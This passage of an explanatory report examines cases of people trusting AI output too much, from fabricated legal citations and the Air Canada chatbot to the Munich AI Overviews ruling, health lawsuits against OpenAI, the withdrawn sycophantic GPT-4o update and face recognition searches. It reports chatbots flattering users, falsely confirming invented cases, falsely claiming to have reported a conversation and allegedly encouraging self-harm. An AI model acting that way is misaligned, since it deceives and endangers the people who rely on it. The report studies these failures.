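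The fabricated decisions looked authentic at a glance. *Varghese* named three real appeal judges and had a docket number and a page reference. But one of the judges sat on a different court, the docket number belonged to another case, and the text began with a claim over one man's death, then turned to another man's missed flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another fabricated decision cited itself as precedent.

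Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis. His affidavit in May implied that this reassurance led him to file the cases. In June, however, he said that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer, and that the reply confirmed his suspicions. If the June account is true, the reassurance came too late to influence the filing. Castel treated the two accounts as contradictory and counted them as evidence of bad faith.

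At the hearing, Schwartz described what he had thought when he could not find the cases: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." He said he had never thought ChatGPT could invent a case, and pointed to the case names, the judges from the right courts and the detailed facts. His explanation is believable for the original filing, when he was new to both the tool and the area of law. It is much less believable for April, because Castel found that by then Schwartz knew that two of the cases very probably did not exist and avoided confirming it. The case is good evidence of overreliance in its first weeks, but after that it mostly shows lawyers trying to avoid admitting a mistake.

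Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for legal work. He also wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases.

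### Why the fabricated cases were hard to doubt

A legal citation such as "925 F.3d 1339" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. A complete citation used to be a fair sign that somebody had opened the book, because there was no easier way to produce one. A language model can generate a citation in the right format without looking anything up. The volume and page in this example exist, but they belong to a different case from the one cited.

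Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, but a search engine can return no results. His failed search on Fastcase was useful because it might have meant that no court had ever accepted his argument. ChatGPT generated cases without looking anything up, so it kept producing them when he asked for more.

The output also lacked a link to any court record, so Schwartz had to leave the chat and search elsewhere. When he found nothing, he could blame his database, which he knew was incomplete, rather than doubt that the case existed. A link that failed to open the decision would have made that explanation harder to believe.

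Asking a chatbot to verify its own citations in the same chat is a weak check because it can confirm fabricated cases almost as often as real ones, and a check is useful only if the two would produce different results. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a chatbot's citations are real, and that when users ask, it confirms 95% of the real ones and 90% of the fabricated ones. A confirmed citation then has only a 51% chance of being real (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)), barely higher than before the user asked. Suppose instead that the user searches a database that holds 95% of real cases and no fabricated ones. A case that turns up is real, and one that doesn't has only about a 5% chance of being real.

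Schwartz was still at fault. He knew of free websites where he could have looked up a citation, and a careful reading of the excerpts would have raised doubts. Castel did not examine what warnings ChatGPT displayed, and he did not need to decide how much the product contributed to the error. Experiments that vary citations and confident wording one at a time are better suited to answering that question.

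### A database of 2,184 decisions

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by Damien Charlotin, covers decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material from an AI system. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the list had 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

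eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded 149 cases on the list in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. The list grew by nearly 90 cases a month in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about 150 a month since. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection alone explained the rise, because so few cases from 2023 and 2024 had come to light. This argument is not strong, because few opponents were looking for fabricated citations in those years and hardly anyone rechecks the citations in old filings.

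The list cannot show how often people misplace their trust in AI, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many fabricated citations courts have missed. Not every entry records a punishment, either. Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, and 116 of them recorded a professional sanction. Where a dollar figure appeared, the median was $3,000.

The count makes it harder to blame these errors on lawyers not knowing that AI systems invent cases. Schwartz could say in 2023 that he had no idea ChatGPT made things up, but by 2026 few lawyers can have missed the news. Vaquill still counted 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026 by 12 October, compared with 207 in all of 2025 and four in 2023. Many of these lawyers presumably knew that AI systems fabricate cases but didn't suspect the citation in front of them. More general warnings are therefore unlikely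 to help much. It might help more if the AI product or the filing system checked each citation against a database.

### Research products sold to lawyers

As a remedy, legal publishers connected language models to real databases. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection of documents and the model writes an answer from the results. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading legal research products of this kind in an audit associated with Stanford University, published in 2025. They found error rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

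Those figures describe the products of the time and are a poor guide to current error rates, but they help explain how a lawyer could trust such a tool too much. A tool that is right between two-thirds and five-sixths of the time will pass most casual checks, so a lawyer who tries a few questions may be impressed. But if a brief relies on ten answers, each with an independent 17% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 84%.

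Retrieval also changes the kind of mistake a lawyer has to look for. A model can find a real case but misstate what the court decided, and a lawyer has to read the case to catch that error, not just confirm that it exists. The fabricated *Varghese* decision already contained errors of this sort. Some of the precedents it cited were real and had correct page references, but they did not discuss the subject at hand or did not contain the words quoted from them.

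A federal appeals court dealt with a product of this kind in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. The lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw, a database that Schwartz's firm had lacked. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The provider's reputation is a kind of design feature, since a lawyer who would never rely on ChatGPT alone for a citation may well accept one from a publisher whose reports they have used for years.

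*Farris* is not unusual in Vaquill's count. Most of the American entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool, but 117 do. Of those, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many lawyers use each product, so these figures do not show which is safer.

Courts have become stricter with lawyers who conceal the source of an error. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

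### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

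This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page on the airline's website, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

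Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on documents alone in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

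Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but this defence failed because the airline never produced them.

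The argument that the customer should have checked the answer deserves more credit than Rivers gave it, because the answer itself linked to the correct page. But a link usually looks like an offer of further detail, and a customer who already has a clear answer has little reason to open it. Even a customer who opened it would have found that the airline had contradicted itself. The more specific page might seem the safer guide, but only the airline knew which statement was right.

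Rivers awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees. The screenshot is strong evidence that Moffatt relied on a wrong answer, and the prompt application for a refund supports this. There is less evidence about the chatbot's design, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. A language model may have generated the answer, or an employee may have written it in advance. One wrong answer also does not show how often the chatbot was wrong.

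### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are summaries, written by a language model, that appear with its search results. Link symbols in the text open a box of related web pages. In January 2026, a search for the German company name Verlagshaus24 together with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced an overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and included advice on what to do.

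The overview had confused two Munich publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies, and the first article it cited, by a law firm, did not mention the publishers. Google's autocomplete had also helped prompt the question by suggesting "scam" to people who typed the company's name. The wording of the search invited a particular answer, as Schwartz's requests for supporting cases had.

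The publishers complained to Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later, a search still returned a similar text. On 28 May, a regional court, LG München I (2026, case 26 O 869/26), granted most of the interim injunction the publishers had requested. Google must not repeat the false claims, or it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

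Google argued that it ran a search engine, which automatically displays information from other people's websites. Germany's highest civil court had ruled in 2018 that search engines need to act only once somebody alerts them to an obvious violation of the law. Google also pointed to customers' complaints on review sites about the publishers, and noted that the disputed text no longer appeared.

The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and, above all, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to hold responsible, because the owners of those pages had never made the claims. It also noted that Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm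 Speaks?*, considers the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual.

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not excuse a false statement. It relied on German press law, under which a newspaper is responsible for a front page that makes sense on its own, even if a reader could learn more inside. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* quotes the court's finding that users "generally have no reason to review the displayed answer". The court also said that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

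That last observation applies to many AI products. A company that advertises a quick answer is offering to save users the work of reading the sources, so it cannot easily defend a wrong answer by saying that they should have read them. The court did not need to establish how often people follow such links, but surveys and click data show this.

The ruling is weaker evidence about users' behaviour than its language suggests. The injured parties were the publishers, and the court did not identify any reader who believed the overview or stopped buying from them. It applied the legal standard of how an ordinary reader would understand the text. The case documents a false output and a design that discouraged checking, but not an instance of a user relying on that output.

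Google said on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes a Google statement that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it does not help a company defamed by the rest, and a good record also leads readers to stop checking.

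Other German courts have not settled the matter. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Four days after the Munich decision, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's claims over AI-generated content about imitation scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the two decisions together, but they do not directly conflict because the Berlin claims concerned trade marks and unfair competition.

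### Who should have checked?

In the citation cases, courts blamed the lawyers who used the AI, while in the other two they blamed the company that provided it. Part of the difference comes from who the parties were. Castel was deciding whether lawyers had broken a rule about court filings, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not a party. His ruling therefore does not show that ChatGPT's design was blameless.

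Both men could have checked easily, Schwartz by looking up his citations on a free website and Moffatt by clicking on a link. But Schwartz, unlike Moffatt, had a duty to check and strong reasons for doubt. Court rules require a reasonable inquiry before filing, because a false citation harms opponents, judges and clients. Schwartz had also searched for a case and failed to find it. Moffatt had asked an airline about its own refund policy, normally the best source, and had no warning that the answer was wrong.

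The companies were also better placed to prevent the error. Air Canada controlled both the chatbot and the page that contradicted it, and Google had the sources its overview was supposed to draw on. These facts make it fair to treat the lawyer and the airline customer differently.

The distinction is harder to defend for people without a lawyer, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, or 59%. The rule that Castel applied covers them too, although many have no more legal training than Moffatt and no subscription to a legal database. Courts need a rule like this because a fabricated case wastes an opponent's time whoever files it. But most of these people can't be faulted as trained professionals who should have known better, so the case for expecting more of the product is stronger.

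Neither the Munich ruling nor *Moffatt*, where the airline never produced its contract terms, tested whether a clear warning next to a wrong answer would protect a company. The Munich court noted that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a company could argue that a prominent warning would have changed the result. But the court also found that the mere possibility of checking the overview did not excuse Google, which suggests that a warning might not have helped.

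Holding companies liable also has a drawback. Techdirt points out that no provider can guarantee correct answers, and that some might withdraw their products from countries that follow the Munich court. A narrower rule, requiring providers to check an overview only after someone complains, could reduce that risk. The Munich court left open whether that would be enough, since the publishers had complained and Google had not fixed the problem. The narrower rule would have protected the publishers from February onwards, but it would do little for a user like Moffatt, who learns of the error only after it has cost them money.

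The main question these rulings leave open is how much responsibility vendors bear for AI products sold to lawyers. A lawyer who files a false citation from such a product has failed in a duty to the court, whatever the vendor promised, but the vendor may have contributed by presenting the product as reliable. The Miami jury in the Benavides case could divide responsibility between a driver and Tesla, but a judge deciding whether to sanction a lawyer has no reason to assign the vendor a share.

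## Case reports and lawsuits: chatbots trusted with health and personal distress

People also ask chatbots about their symptoms, medicines and despair, and some have come to serious harm afterwards. The evidence in these cases is weaker than in the court rulings because no judge has yet tested most of it.

A clinical case report, which the treating doctors publish in a journal, is the best source on what happened to the patient. The doctors examined him, ran the tests and had no financial stake in the answer, but they may know about the chatbot only from what he told them. A transcript is the best source on what the chatbot wrote, though it leaves out whatever the user did and thought away from the screen. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is a weaker source than either, because one side's lawyers write it to win and choose which messages to quote. The quotations may well be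 accurate, since the company can check them against its own logs, but the claims based on them are allegations until a court tests them.

### Sodium bromide in place of table salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) traced his psychosis to bromide, a chemical once sold in sedatives in the United States. Regulators removed it from medicines between 1975 and 1989.

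The first clue was a blood test that seemed to show far too much chloride. Bromide can register as chloride with the laboratory's method, and a dedicated test measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) but could find advice only on cutting out sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was well, without medication, two weeks after he left.

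His doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read there that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought the answer had probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, as they presumed a medical professional would.

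The blood test proves that he took bromide, but the only evidence that ChatGPT led him to it is his own account. The answer he received may have been correct for the question he typed. If so, the failure was that nobody connected a fact about chemistry with his plan to eat the chemical, and a single question about his purpose could have revealed that plan. OpenAI told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* in 2025 that it was working to reduce such risks and training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

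### A pastor who stayed in his recliner

Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. In the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, persuaded him to rest at home for weeks until blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him.

Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms until 2024, when they diagnosed a gut disorder and chronic prostatitis. When he asked ChatGPT that October why his thigh went numb, it explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, he alleges, ChatGPT was interpreting his test results without that advice and offering him a treatment plan.

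In June 2025 he began to have severe dizzy spells, one of which forced him to abandon a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and endorsed his decision to stay in his recliner. Two days after the sermon he lay on the floor, unable to stand, and sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his chair. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him instructions for crawling back but did not advise him to get urgent help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for avoiding the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". Shortly before he collapsed in July, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT described as "not something dangerous".

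Hospital staff found that Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, which doctors attributed to his lack of movement. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

| | Bromide case | Winters (alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Unknown, because the doctors had no log | Authoritative and flattering, with religious language that matched his own |
| Follow-up questions | None about purpose, in the doctors' own test | Questions and offers that led to more plans, rather than to an examination |
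| Referral | No specific health warning, in the doctors' own test | Advice to see a professional in early replies, which later became rare |

Winters claims both that ChatGPT's advice to keep still gave him blood clots and that its reassurance delayed the diagnosis of clots he already had. His doctors thought that smaller embolisms might explain his earlier dizziness, which supports the second claim but makes it less likely that the advice caused the first clots. The dizziness also confined him to his chair regardless of what ChatGPT wrote.

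A court would also have to consider what he would have done without the chatbot. His wife is a registered nurse, and relatives urged him to get medical care. He may have ignored them because of ChatGPT or because he had already lost faith in doctors. The emergency staff's opinion in June would also have reassured most people.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never substitute for medical care. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind medical decisions oversimplifies the problem, according to a Reuters story published by ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). Winters wants damages and an order that ChatGPT end conversations in which a user needs immediate medical help. He also wants the court to pause the release of a specialised health version until outside auditors examine its safety.

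In another lawsuit, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended a mixture of drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, is also suing. He alleges that the chatbot helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon afterwards, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

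OpenAI says 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. Winters's lawyers put the daily number at "hundreds of millions" and attribute it to OpenAI, which is a good reason to check the other numbers in their complaint.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and came to confide in it, and that over several months it gave him encouragement and practical information about suicide. They also allege that the chatbot discouraged him when he considered letting his family see his distress.

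His parents' lawyers counted 377 messages that OpenAI's software had flagged for self-harm, and they argue that the company could have ended the conversations or alerted someone. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also said he had broken its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself had suggested how to bypass them.

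Both counts may be right, since ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline and then carried on with the conversation. Winters complains that referrals stopped, while the dispute in Raine is about referrals that continued and changed nothing. Designing the chatbot to make more referrals would therefore not have answered the Raine parents' complaint. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public has only the extracts that each side selected. In September 2025 the company introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when its systems detect signs of acute distress in a teenager.

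### Allan Brooks and the mathematics that did not exist

Allan Brooks, a Canadian in his late forties, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and work tasks, according to his amended complaint, *Brooks v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law, 2025). He gave journalists the whole conversation, so his case can be documented without relying on the complaint. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Freedman (2025), follows the conversation over 21 days and about 300 hours in May 2025.

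Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about pi. ChatGPT praised his ideas, then told him that he had founded a new branch of mathematics, and later that his discovery could break the encryption that protects the internet. Brooks wrote to government agencies and security experts to warn them. None of the mathematics was useful. Over the conversation, Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

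Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and each time it reassured him. He made the same mistake as Schwartz, relying on the chatbot to check its own claims, although he had far more reason to feel that he had been careful. He stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was true as close to zero.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcript with software that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built to detect such patterns. In a sample of about 200 ChatGPT messages, the software classed more than 85% as unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. Adler also found that ChatGPT had told Brooks it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do.

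This is the clearest instance of misplaced trust among the cases about distress, because the output was false, Brooks acted on it, and the record is complete. The case cannot be used to estimate how many people have had the same conversation and dismissed what the chatbot told them.

### Features that matter more in a long conversation

The plaintiffs in the California cases blame the same set of features. Their petition, attached to the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), lists persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, an insistence on continuing the conversation, and availability at any hour. OpenAI disputes that these features make the product defective, and each has an ordinary use.

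Sycophancy harms users by removing disagreement. A friend who hears a strange theory usually shows some doubt, which gives the other person a reason to stop. If a chatbot agrees every time, the user grows more confident without any new evidence. Human-like cues make that agreement feel like another person's judgement. Winters, for example, alleges that replies in the style of a sermon convinced him that ChatGPT understood his spiritual life as well as his illness.

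In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on a user's earlier conversations even if the user hadn't asked it to remember them. According to Winters's complaint, ChatGPT had stored that he believed in "trusting God more", and it brought up his Bible studies in replies about dizziness. Memory could make medical advice safer by recalling an allergy or a previous crisis. But it also removes an accidental safeguard, which was that a new chat started without the assumptions of the old one.

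Prompts to continue are offers at the end of a reply, such as "Would you like specific strategies to target your situation?" They save the user from having to think of the next question, but they also remove a natural point to stop and call a doctor.

Finally, the safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A language model generates each reply from all the text before it, so after several hundred messages that treat a delusion as fact, a reply that accepts the delusion fits the conversation better than one that disputes it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. Even if the safeguards did not weaken, a longer conversation would be more likely to include an unsafe reply. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 200 replies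 would have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

GPT-4o had all of these features at once, so the cases cannot show how much each one contributed.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. In its second account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI is unusually frank about how a product becomes less trustworthy while its users like it more.

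After a chatbot's initial training, software scores its answers and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. The score combines several reward signals, and for this update OpenAI added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. People tend to press thumbs-up for answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

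OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Raising the weight from the lower value to the higher one switches training from favouring candour to favouring flattery, although nobody asked for flattery and the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

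OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users liked the new version in a trial, but the trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it mostly measured whether users were pleased. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were favourable. The company also found that memory could make the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

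OpenAI said that it would start testing for sycophancy before launches, let behaviour problems block a release even when other metrics looked good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and invite some users to try updates early. It admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The withdrawn version of GPT-4o does not explain the best-known cases. Raine died two weeks before its release. Brooks's long conversation took place in May and Winters's dizzy spells in June, both after OpenAI had restored an earlier version. If these accounts are right, the sycophancy that harmed them was in the ordinary product, which OpenAI kept in service until February 2026.

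### How common such conversations are

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave OpenAI's first estimates for ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used the conversation as its unit instead. Software classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

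| What the company counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| The same | 0.01% | Messages |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality (Sharma and colleagues) | About 1 in 1,300 | Conversations |

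The choice of denominator affects how common these cases seem. Among 800 million users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million, though one message in 10,000 sounds negligible. The rows for ChatGPT and Claude are not comparable, because OpenAI counts a person after a single such conversation, even if they had dozens of others that week.

OpenAI's figures also count distress regardless of its cause. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many in crisis in any given week, and some of them will have received good advice. The company warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and measure, and that its estimates might change. Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring the chatbot's own contribution, but they counted potential for harm and could seldom see what the user did next. Users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations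 with moderate or severe potential to distort, the same pattern that had skewed OpenAI's training a year earlier.

OpenAI reported some improvement along with its estimates. In a test the company wrote, using deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the replies from its updated GPT-5 model met OpenAI's own standards, compared with 77% for the previous version.

### Where the lawsuits stand

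In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including those of the Raines and Brooks. OpenAI supported the petition. Adam Raine's father and a bank that is the plaintiff in another of the suits opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to manage them together, and did not consider whether any of the allegations were true. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the cases described in the petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Winters's suit has since joined the group, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

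The number of suits has kept growing, with more than 20 pending against OpenAI by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Four more people or families sued in San Francisco in October.

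US states are now suing too. Florida filed first, on 1 June 2026, with an 83-page complaint alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling the company a public nuisance, as KSBY News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

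Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October lawsuits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, without good grounds, that its products were safe. The states also object to its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Their examples range from encouraging delusions to giving bad tax advice. A state might win on the safety claims without proving that ChatGPT made any particular person ill, which is the hardest thing for the private plaintiffs to prove.

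### Were these users already unwell?

People who are lonely, frightened or becoming ill have more reason than others to talk to a chatbot for hours. If they later have a crisis, the conversation may have been a symptom rather than a cause. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it points to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. Some plaintiffs concede part of it. A Californian who sued in July 2026 already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Brooks's case is harder to explain this way because he had no history of mental illness, but one case doesn't settle the question for other users.

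It is also hard to separate cause from effect in studies of heavy users. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but each participant decided how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

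Better evidence would come from keeping the user constant and changing the product. Hill and Freedman did this on a small scale with the Brooks transcript. They had two other chatbots, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continue the conversation from various points, and both went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had. But Gemini had dismissed the idea when Brooks described it in a new chat. That difference can be explained by the text accumulated in the conversation rather than by his state of mind. Hill and Freedman did not test whether a less susceptible person would have stopped reading on the first day.

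With complete chat logs and medical records from before the first conversation, researchers could check whether the delusion first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the user was already getting worse. The order of events would still not prove the cause, because an illness can begin before anyone records it.

The most convincing evidence would come from giving a feature to some users at random. Suppose 10 million people had long-term memory switched on and another 10 million had it off. Later, 2,000 people in the first group and 1,500 in the second went to hospital with psychosis. Because the groups were chosen at random, earlier illness would be about equally common in both, so the feature would account for about 500 cases. The other 1,500 in the first group would have happened anyway. Both explanations would be partly right, and a lawyer could find 2,000 sympathetic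 plaintiffs without knowing which 500 the feature had harmed.

Hospital records are a better measure than messages for such a comparison, because a warmer chatbot might lead people to disclose more distress without causing any. A deliberate trial would be hard to justify now that companies suspect harm, but studying past releases may work nearly as well. When OpenAI introduced its broader memory in April 2025, it did not at first offer it in the European Union or Britain, so similar people had different products. The company knows which users had which features and when, and the coordinated lawsuits may force it to disclose some of those records.

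## Police records and hospital audits: scores treated as findings

Allan Brooks and Scott Winters were the people most harmed by their own trust in ChatGPT. When a detective or a doctor trusts a system too much, the person harmed is a suspect or a patient. Lawsuits have made some of the police files public, and researchers in hospitals have compared a model's scores with patients' outcomes.

### How a face recognition search works

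Police who have a picture of an unknown suspect can search for the face in a database of driving licence photos and mugshots. King (2023) explains the process in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, written for a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit. Software finds the face in the picture (the probe image) and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares this template with the stored template of every photo in the database, gives each pair a similarity score, and lists the highest-scoring photos.

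The police can set a minimum score or have the software return a fixed number of candidates. The Michigan State Police used a fixed number. Each of its two search engines searched about 49 million photos and returned either 243 candidates or none. If the culprit is not in the database, such a search can still return a full list of other people. Even if the list includes him, as many as 242 of the 243 candidates are innocent.

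A larger database also contains more lookalikes. If the software mistook one stranger for another once in a million comparisons, a search of 49 million photos would turn up about 49 false matches.

Each company's software scores similarity on its own scale, and a score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. In tests that King cites, the best algorithms reached 99.99% accuracy on a database of 12 million mugshots, but those tests used good photos. A police officer who has heard that figure could easily expect far too much from a search that starts with a blurred still.

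### Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020

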